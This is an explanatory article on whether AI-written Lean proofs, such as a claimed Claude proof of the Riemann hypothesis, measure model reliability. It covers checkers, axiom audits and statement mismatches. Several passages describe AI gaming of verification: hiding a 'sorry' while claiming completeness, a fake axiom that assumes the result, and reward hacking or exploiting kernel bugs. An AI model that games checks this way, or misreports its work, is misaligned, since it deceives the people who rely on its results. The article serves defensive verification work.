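# AI-produced proofs as a measure of model reliability

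## Proofs, proof checkers and the meaning of reliability

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted facts to a conclusion. Artificial intelligence systems, chiefly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now write proofs of hard theorems, including some that no human had managed to prove. Proofs are easier to mark right or wrong than much of what these systems produce, because software or expert readers can check them. It is less clear what a proof that passes the check shows about the system that wrote it.

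The question became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI announced a computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Volunteers and developers certified the Riemann proof a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These checks apply to particular proofs, but someone deciding whether to give the same model another task wants to know how often it gets things right and whether it admits when it has failed.

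### Why checking is easier than finding

Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* explains what a theorem is using the claim that there is no largest whole number. One proof is that for any whole number *n*, *n* + 1 is also a whole number and is larger than *n*, so no whole number is the largest. The proof treats both facts about *n* + 1 as already established, and a reader who accepts them must accept the conclusion.

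Checking a proof of this kind takes far less work than inventing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks to develop the Riemann proof, for a problem that had been open since 1859. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that one checking program got through the finished proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

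At least in principle, everything needed to check a proof is on the page, which is true of little else that people ask of AI systems. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and checking a summary of a long contract requires reading the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In practice, though, mathematicians leave out steps they consider routine, and how much they leave out determines how the proof has to be checked.

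### Referees and kernels

Mathematicians normally write *prose proofs*, in ordinary mathematical language, for other mathematicians to read. A journal sends the paper to referees, who try to follow the argument and look for gaps. This has worked well enough for centuries, but it is slow and sometimes fails. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that after Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair. Refereeing worked in that case, but Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, worries about the cases where nobody looks closely. He told Vice in 2019 that mathematicians often accept a long result because a respected senior colleague has cited it, and that he believed no human, living or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

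Language models make the referee's job harder. Referees used to get a useful hint from the writing, since weak mathematicians usually also wrote badly and stressed the wrong things. Terence Tao of UCLA told Live Science that AI "has broken that signal" because the models' arguments look convincing whether or not they are correct.

The other route is a *formal proof*, written in the language of a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians; others include Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013, originally with software in mind. Its users share a library, Mathlib, which as of October 2026 held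 nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can cite anything in the library, as a paper cites earlier papers.

Lean has two layers. The outer layer is large and flexible. It lets users write in something close to mathematical notation, and it offers *tactics*, small programs that fill in stretches of argument automatically. It then translates what the users and tactics produce into a fully explicit proof in Lean's core logic. The inner layer is the *kernel*, a small program that reads the explicit proof and accepts or rejects it. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, because the kernel checks every tactic's output. A faulty tactic just produces a proof that fails. Course notes from MIT class code from language models with tactics as "untrusted search".

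The kernel checks a file in the same way whether a Fields medallist or a language model wrote it. The language model is statistical and can produce a plausible error at any point, whereas the kernel applies fixed rules literally. Because the two programs have so little in common, using one to check the other is not circular, although Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that it sounds so. The kernel can still have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, many of them found with AI help, and recommends running a proof through several independently written checkers because they are unlikely to share a mistake.

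### Reading a theorem in Lean

Here is the claim about whole numbers again, this time with its proof in Lean:

```
theorem no_largest (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n < m :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The first line is the *formal statement*. It starts with the keyword `theorem` and a name, `no_largest`, which later proofs can use to cite the result. The bracket `(n : Nat)` introduces *n* as an arbitrary natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The claim after the next colon is that there exists, written `∃`, a natural number *m* such that *n* is less than *m*.

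The symbol `:=` marks the end of the statement and the start of the proof. To prove that something exists, it is enough to give an example and show that it qualifies, so the proof is a pair. It consists of the number `n + 1` and `Nat.lt_add_one n`, the name of a fact in Lean's library that *n* is less than *n* + 1. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function, where the statement is the type signature, the proof is the body, and checking the proof means confirming that the body has the type given in the signature. Replacing `n + 1` with `n` in the second line makes Lean reject the file, because the proof would then have to show that *n* is less than itself, which the library fact does not show.

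An author who has the statement but no proof yet can write this:

```
theorem no_largest (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n < m := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, the word `by` introduces tactics, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a way to keep a syntactically correct skeleton while parts are incomplete, and Lean prints a warning wherever a proof uses it. Large collaborations depend on `sorry`. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), project leader Alex Kontorovich describes how volunteers formalized the prime number theorem from a "blueprint" of all the intermediate statements and their dependencies. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would each take one unsolved goal.

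`sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which according to the Lean reference manual can be used to prove anything, so it can fill a gap in the proof of a false theorem as easily as a true one. The editor's blue double check mark beside a theorem means that the kernel has accepted that theorem's own proof, but the mark still appears when a lemma the proof relies on depends on `sorry`. The command `#print axioms no_largest` reveals this dependence by listing every axiom the theorem rests on, directly or through other results. A complete ordinary proof should rest on at most Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that depends on `sorry`, even indirectly, is unfinished and shouldn't be counted among an AI system's successes, even if the rest of it is correct.

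A proof checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement. The Lean manual's chapter on validation distinguishes the validity of a proof from the meaning of the theorem, and the kernel checks only the first. A reader can see at a glance what a one-line claim about natural numbers means, but this is rarely possible in research mathematics.

### How mathematicians came to accept machine checking

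The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, was the first famous theorem whose proof relied on a computer. In 1976 mathematicians broke the problem into thousands of cases and wrote programs to verify each one. Anyone who accepted the result had to trust those programs, and confidence grew only gradually. By 2005 there was a formal proof, which required trust in a general-purpose proof assistant instead of code written for a single theorem.

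In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers pile oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years checking the proof and were still only "99%" sure of it, according to Xataka. Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof in a form that a proof assistant could check. He announced the project in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 person-years of work and produced some 500,000 lines.

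Peter Scholze wanted a proof checked to convince himself, whereas Hales had wanted to convince the world, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, had worked out a crucial proof in his head during an exhausting week in July 2019 and was not certain it was correct. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that nobody else knew the area well enough to settle the question. In December 2020 he asked the Lean community to check the proof, calling the result perhaps his most important theorem to date. Johan Commelin led about a dozen mathematicians in the project, named the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and in May 2021 they finished checking the part Scholze doubted most. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* reports that the project drastically changed his view of what proof assistants can do. The proof needed only minor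 corrections, according to slides from Lean (2026), and Commelin's team verified and even simplified it without fully understanding it.

After that, the main remaining objection was the labour of formalization. Scholze found his proof in a week, but a team needed about six months to formalize the doubtful part, so checking was easier than finding only once somebody had translated the proof into formal language. Floris van Doorn of Bonn told Spektrum that a single page of textbook proof could take days or weeks to formalize, even with all the concepts already in the library. AI systems then learned to do this translation. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Tao now tells strangers who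 write to him claiming to have proved a conjecture to check it in Lean first.

In the Kepler and Liquid Tensor projects, people found the argument and a machine checked it. Nobody treated Flyspeck, the Kepler project, as a test of how much to rely on Thomas Hales. When a language model writes the proof, people do want to use the result to judge how much to rely on the model, because the same model will answer many other questions, most of which no proof checker will verify.

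### Measuring the system

Suppose a system attempts 100 problems. It presents proofs for 40 of them and states that it has no proof for the other 60. These 60 statements are *abstentions*. Of the 40 proofs, 30 are correct. The system's *solve rate*, the share of attempted problems for which it gives a correct proof, is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Its *claim precision*, the share of the proofs it presents that are correct, is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

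The table shows how far the two rates can move independently. In the second row, the same system writes its proofs in Lean and withholds any that Lean's kernel rejects. The third row is for a system that submits something for every problem.

| | Proofs presented | Correct | Solve rate | Claim precision | Correct or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 40 | 30 | 30% | 75% | 90% |
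| Same system, kernel filter | 30 | 30 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| System that never abstains | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

All three systems solve 30 problems. A proof from the third is more likely to be wrong than right, while a user of the second can trust every proof, assuming that the formal statements say what they should. The model is the same in the first two rows and made the same ten mistakes in both, but in the second row the checker caught them. A perfect record of kernel-checked proofs therefore measures the reliability of the model and the checker together. Without the checker, which is unavailable for nearly every task outside mathematics, the ten mistakes would reach the user.

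*Reliability* here means how often a system's output is correct, or flagged as uncertain, over a stated range of tasks. The last column gives it for these 100 problems. The solve rate is also needed, because a system that abstained on every problem would score 100% and be useless. The range of tasks is just as important, since a system that is 90% reliable on olympiad problems may not be on research questions.

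Real announcements seldom supply the numbers for such a table. Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model in October 2026, and that three had been retracted by 12 November because of a sign error. If those three count as wrong, claim precision is at most 719 out of 722, or 99.6%. It could be lower, because some of the remaining papers may not have been checked. The solve rate can't be calculated from the number of papers without also knowing how many problems the model attempted.

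*Trustworthiness* requires reliability, but also that the system report honestly on what it did and stay within its instructions. A model that hides a `sorry` three lemmas deep and claims the proof is complete has failed on honesty, even if its other proofs are excellent. Tao told Live Science that AIs given a goal "will cheat like crazy", and the Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones when recommending safeguards. But Breitner, who develops Lean, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions to do so. His observation doesn't cover cheating that requires no bug, such as hiding a `sorry`.

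Four questions about reliability are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence. The first is whether a given proof is correct, which a kernel or a referee can check one proof at a time. The second is how often the system is correct, which requires a fixed set of problems and a count of all its attempts, including failures. The third is whether the system reports when it has no proof, which requires checking whether it abstained in those failures or presented a faulty proof as correct. The fourth is whether any of this holds outside mathematics. Proofs alone cannot settle that, so the same model has to be tested on the other work, where a wrong answer may look as good as a right one and there is no kernel to check it.

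## What a formal check of a proof establishes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he believed he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There was no paper with the note, and the proof was a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Hindustan Times reported Alpöge as saying that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Nobody has refereed the proof in the usual sense, and confidence in it comes almost entirely from software.

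The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes in a complex number and returns another. The inputs for which it returns zero are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. Riemann claimed that every other zero has a real part of ½. Alpöge's library proves this and four further theorems, one of which is the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

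### The four criteria

"Checked in Lean" can mean anything from a blue mark in an editor to a week of checking by several independent programs. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published a post on Xena with four questions to ask before accepting the phrase, particularly when an AI system wrote the code. He thought that Lean code carries an important signal, but only after some tests, which in many cases nobody had yet run. He was arguing against two views he had heard. One was that a paper with Lean code must be right because that is how Lean works. The other was that a Lean check is worth very little, because Lean has had bugs and AI systems "will reward hack", meaning that they exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

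The Lean and Mathlib communities used his questions as their criteria for the Riemann proof:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The library compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the library proves is that formal statement and not some other one.
- The proof is valid, so that proof checkers accept every step.

On 21 November they announced that the proof met all four.

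The formal statement is Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which was settled before Claude had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the definition as part of a project to add the theory of these functions to Mathlib. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted it, and Alpöge's library imports it unchanged. Most AI-produced theorems have no ready-made formal statement, and deciding whether the formal version matches the claim can be the hardest part of checking them. The other three criteria concern code, and a series of programs can test them.

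### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Lean compiles a library's modules in dependency order and reports an error if a tactic fails, a proof is incomplete or the kernel rejects a step. Successful compilation therefore rules out ordinary failures such as unfinished arguments and steps that don't follow.

Compiling code on this scale takes substantial work. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the files in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in principle delete everything on the machine. His computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the library compiled. ENTER.CO's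 *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, reproduced the proof file byte for byte. This agreement makes it very unlikely that the result came from one faulty or tampered computer.

Compilation leaves an easy way to cheat. Lean lets users declare new axioms, and it accepts an axiom without proof, since that is what an axiom is. This file compiles:

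```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts the theorem because it follows in one step from `shortcut`, an axiom that assumes it. In a library of 175,187 modules, such a line would be hard to find by reading. The *axiom audit* finds it immediately, because `#print axioms riemannHypothesis` would list `shortcut`.

A Lean proof can depend on the three standard axioms without causing concern. Under `propext`, two statements are equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a mathematician treat equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` provides an element of any collection known to be non-empty, even without a rule for picking one. Most working mathematicians use all three without thinking about it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,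 Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, reports that Alpöge's five theorems depend on these three axioms and no others. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out a doctored library with, for example, a more convenient definition of the zeta function.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the audit matters by presenting a short, fake proof that received Lean's blue check marks. Lean can carry out a calculation by applying its logical rules or, much faster, by running compiled machine code and accepting the result. The two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text string when the position was extremely large. The logical rules gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore derive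 that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

The kernel was not at fault, and the audit exposed the trick because Lean records each use of compiled code as an extra axiom. But someone who looked only at the check marks would have accepted the proof. The flaw was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The Riemann audit lists no axiom for compiled code, so the proof can't depend on this flaw or on any other disagreement of the same type.

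### Replaying the proof and exporting it

Lean also lets users write programs that run during compilation. Such a program can add a theorem to Lean's internal records without the kernel checking it. The audit wouldn't reveal this, because the entry is a theorem, not an axiom. *Kernel replay* catches it by reading the compiled files from disk and running every stored proof through the kernel. Replay also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has approved.

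Replay still has a weakness when the code comes from an untrusted source, because the user must first compile the library, which means running whatever programs are in it. The Lean manual warns that code from a determined attacker can compromise the user's machine at that stage, after which no later check on the machine can be trusted. It recommends its strictest procedure for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI.

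The first step is to convert the proof into an *inert export*. A program writes out every definition and every explicit proof as plain data, with nothing that can run. For the Riemann proof, the export is about 61.6 billion bytes. Sutherland posted it in compressed form along with its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone can download the export and check it on a clean machine with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, without using the code that Claude helped to write.

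Because the export is only data, programs other than Lean can read it. Chris Bailey wrote one, *nanoda*, in Rust. The official kernel is in C++, but Mario Carneiro wrote a kernel in Lean itself, *lean4lean*, which Sutherland ran on the compiled modules one by one. Recent versions of Lean come with two more checkers, *con-leche* and *con-ron*.

The theorem a reader sees may still differ from the theorem the kernel checked. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a line that appears to state the Riemann hypothesis could stand for something trivial. In the Lean users' chat forum, Rute (2025) asked for a tool that would compare a proved theorem with a trusted reference statement and trace its axioms. He would accept a tool that rejected some good proofs as long as it never passed a bad one. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, December 2025) describes hobbyists and cranks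 starting to offer Lean files as evidence for their proofs, while AI tools were making such files easier to write.

*Comparator* is a tool of the kind he described. A trusted person writes a *challenge file* containing the statement to be proved, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, checks the export with one or more kernels, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge. The configuration shown in its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits only the three standard axioms, so Comparator repeats the axiom audit where the submitted code can't interfere with it. The challenge file for the Riemann proof states the five theorems and imports only Mathlib.

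### The checks on the Riemann proof

Sutherland put the results on a public page and updated it as they came in. These are the main ones as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November, the day of the announcement.

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) and running time |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation of all 175,187 modules | Passed, no errors | 16:43 |
| Axiom audit of the five theorems | Passed, three standard axioms only | Not listed |
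| Replay of every module through Lean's kernel | Passed, no rejections | About 18:17 |
| nanoda on the full export | Accepted | 19:05, after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version, on the full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 21:19, after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison with the challenge file | All five theorems match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, module by module | Passed, five modules on a second run | About 21:55 |
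| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined | – |
| lean4lean, copy bundled with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read files from Lean 4.33 | – |
| Lean's official kernel on the full export | Running | – |
| Comparator from start to finish | Running | – |

The refusals aren't evidence of an error in the proof. A checker *declines* a file when it meets something it doesn't support, and reaches no verdict. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. The newest con-leche supports it and accepted the proof. The copy of lean4lean that couldn't read the files came with a newer release of Lean than the proof uses, and the copy that passed was built with the proof's release. Five modules hit lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it.

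The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for proof checkers, also counts declined files separately from rejections. The Arena's *sonanoda* reports that an experimental offshoot of nanoda accepts 100 of 102 valid test proofs and rejects all 49 invalid ones. Failing to accept two valid proofs inconveniences whoever wrote them, but accepting even one invalid proof, a *false acceptance*, would mean the checker could not guarantee that a proof is correct.

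It is less clear how the two unfinished runs ended. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities listed the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export, and reported that Comparator had confirmed the match with Mathlib's statement. But menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* found that Sutherland's page still showed some full replays in progress at 16:10 UTC on 22 November, and ENTER.CO identifies two of the checks still running that day as official-kernel runs. The communities may have been relying on another volunteer's run. The official kernel uses a single thread, so it is bound to be slow on a file this large. An unfinished run also leaves only a small gap here, because the official kernel had already accepted each module separately and two other programs had accepted the whole export.

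### When a checker accepts a false proof

A *soundness bug* is a mistake in a kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. It is the most serious fault a proof assistant can have, because one provable contradiction makes every statement provable. Developers fixed several in Lean during the summer of 2026. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not put people using Comparator at risk, and exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where the program would already have had cruder ways to fake a proof.

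The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition, which allowed it to accept an ill-formed expression. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and the Lean team had a fix an hour after his report.

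A week-old copy of nanoda had also accepted the false disproof. Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof used both flaws. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator alone gave no protection because the false proof survived export.

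Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a dozen kernel repairs and improvements. Two of them, including the one for the Collatz bug, fixed soundness bugs that could have misled a Comparator user who had not also enabled an external checker. These repairs were in place before the release of the version Sutherland used for the Riemann proof.

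### Does one computer mark another's homework?

The Collatz episode gives some support to the objection that formal checking is just one computer checking another's work. The main answer, which Hindustan Times gives, is that kernels written in different programming languages can check each other's results. For example, if two checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a given error, and those chances were independent, both would miss it one time in a million.

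That calculation assumes that the checkers fail independently, which is doubtful. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the code from it. The multiplication also works only for accidental errors, and an AI system that is trying to get a file past two checkers may find the one combination that both miss. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, since the false disproof needed two different bugs in two programs, but that users need up-to-date copies of both. That seems right for the Riemann proof. A false version would have had to get past current copies of nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, as well as the official kernel's replay, a few months after a public hunt for this type of bug. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs.

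A more literal version of the homework objection is that Claude helped run the tests on a proof it had helped find, because Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This would be a real problem if the only evidence were a summary written by Claude, but the verdicts came from the checkers, which don't use a language model. Sutherland published their logs, the exported files and the commands needed to repeat the checks, and other people obtained the same export from the source code on their own machines.

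### Checkers that come with a proof of their own

Several kernels can agree and still all be wrong if the rules they implement are inconsistent. The Lean manual lists what a user must still assume after the strictest check: Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, Comparator works correctly, no bug is common to all the checkers, and the challenge file correctly expresses what its author meant.

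Con-leche and con-ron address the first of these assumptions. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, each has a formal proof that it will never pass a false proof as correct, "relative to set theory". The usual way to prove such a guarantee is to translate the logic into sets. Each statement becomes a set, and each proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. A false statement becomes the empty set. One then shows that every rule the checker applies leads from genuine members to genuine members. If the checker accepted a proof of a false statement, the empty set would have a member, which is a contradiction. So as long as set theory is consistent, the checker can't accept such a proof.

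The words "relative to set theory" are needed because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so something has to be assumed. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, extended with infinitely many very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals, is consistent. Few mathematicians worry about that assumption, and if it were false, much more mathematics than the Riemann proof would be in doubt.

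The soundness proof covers con-leche as a mathematical object, but the program that read the 61.6-billion-byte file was compiled machine code running on a physical computer. The fake Fermat proof exploited this kind of difference, between a function's definition and the behavior of its compiled version. The soundness proof is also a formal proof, so some checker had to accept it. And it doesn't show that the challenge file states the right theorem.

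A soundness proof also has to be complete before it can be relied on. Carneiro's lean4lean is part of a long-running project to prove that a Lean kernel implements Lean's logic correctly. In August 2026 the proof of consistency did not yet cover the family of definitions involved in the Collatz bug, and lean4lean had the bug too. De Moura says that finishing that part of the verification would have exposed it.

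### What the certificate leaves open

These checks establish only that a particular statement follows from Lean's axioms, but they establish it about as certainly as anything in mathematics can be. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. That includes Alpöge, who wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He hopes to simplify and explain it.

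Mathematicians had expected for decades that the hypothesis was true, so much of the value of a proof lies in its ideas. According to Understanding AI, the AI proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains new ideas that would be useful elsewhere. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it a week later. No program can certify the draft in its current form, but if the argument is correct, a reader who finishes it will know why the hypothesis is true.

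The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 20 November, before the communities had issued their certificate. Before the institute considers a prize, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean certificate does not replace any of these requirements, so the earliest possible date for an award is late 2028.

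The certificate also doesn't show who found the argument. The checkers would have returned the same results if Alpöge had done nearly all of the work or almost none. Everything known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge, who says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Head Topics, he credits Claude with important ideas for combining existing methods, some of them from areas he doesn't fully understand. His announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he used. menow.fr points out that he describes a research collaboration, and that an ordinary subscriber could not repeat it from the available documents.

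The library also doesn't record how many attempts failed. It holds only the steps that worked, so it can't be used to calculate a solve rate or a claim precision for Claude, even on the Riemann hypothesis alone. Alpöge dates the start of serious work to 6 October and tried various approaches before the breakthrough on 15 November. His work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages in all. Some of those pages presumably contain arguments that looked convincing and were wrong, and it would be useful to know how many, and whether Claude or Alpöge noticed.

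## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

A well-known puzzle asks for three positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that satisfy this equation:

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) = 4

It looks like homework, but the numbers in the smallest solution are about 80 digits long. In Lean the puzzle seems to have a very short proof:

```
theorem puzzle : ∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧
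    a / (b + c) + b / (c + a) + c / (a + b) = 4 :=
  ⟨8, 1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

The symbol `ℕ` means `Nat`, and `∧` means "and". The proof uses the numbers 8, 1 and 1 and leaves the arithmetic to the `norm_num` tactic. Those numbers don't solve the puzzle, since 8/2 + 1/9 + 1/9 is about 4.22. But Lean drops the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so each 1/9 becomes 0 and the total is exactly 4. The file compiles, contains no `sorry` and needs no extra axioms, and any number of independent kernels would accept it.

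The author can repair the statement by converting the numbers to fractions before dividing. The statement would be wrong again if it left out a hypothesis. For example, if it allows any integers instead of requiring positive ones, then 11, 4 and −1 are a solution, because 11/3 + 4/10 − 1/15 = 4.

Division by zero is another trap. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so by convention any number divided by zero is zero. Lean can therefore prove that some real number has a reciprocal of 0. The same convention makes "*x*/*x* = 1 for every real *x*" false unless the author adds the condition that *x* is not 0. Mathematicians leave that condition unsaid because they would never divide by zero.

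Each of these is a *statement mismatch*, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim it is meant to express. The kernel can't detect one because the intended claim isn't part of its input. An author may write the claim in English above the theorem, but Lean ignores comments. One reader of Computational Complexity suggested that a Lean proof is more likely to fail because the statement was coded wrongly than because Lean has a bug.

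Even when the formal statement is correct, the formal proof may not follow the prose proof published with it, which leaves the prose unchecked. The official problem may also not be the question that specialists wanted answered. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has both problems, although its formal statement appears to be right.

### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI developers like to test their systems on them. Problem 124 concerns the powers of a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of these powers, with each used at most once. The bases must be chosen so that the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, these are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

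In late 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof. The formal statement counted 1 as a power of every base, since any number to the power 0 is 1, and this makes the problem easy. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If each power is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it, the possible sums leave no gaps. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of base *d* that come before any power *x* in the list add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, so *x* is at most 1 more than the sum of the powers before it.

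The version that Erdős published with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li in 1996 is much harder. It leaves out the 1s and requires that the bases have no common factor, because without the 1s, even bases would give only even sums. Aristotle's proof doesn't prove this version. Erdős had also posed the problem elsewhere without the condition on common factors, and it isn't clear whether he meant to include the 1s there. So the formal statement was a fair reading of something he wrote, but probably not of the problem he had in mind. Aristotle proved the statement it was given, but it would have been a mistake to count the result as a solution of the 1996 conjecture.

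### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and *π* its pressure, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇π = f,  div u = 0

The first two terms are the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The term with ν is viscosity, which smooths the motion, and ∇π is the push from differences in pressure. On the right, *f* is any external force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians have wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

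The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements:

- A: in infinite space with no external force, every well-behaved smooth starting flow stays smooth forever.
- B: the same holds in a space that repeats periodically.
- C: in infinite space, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force for which no smooth solution of finite energy lasts forever.
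- D: the same happens in a space that repeats periodically.

A and C are not opposites. C lets the prover choose a force, while A has none, so both could be true.

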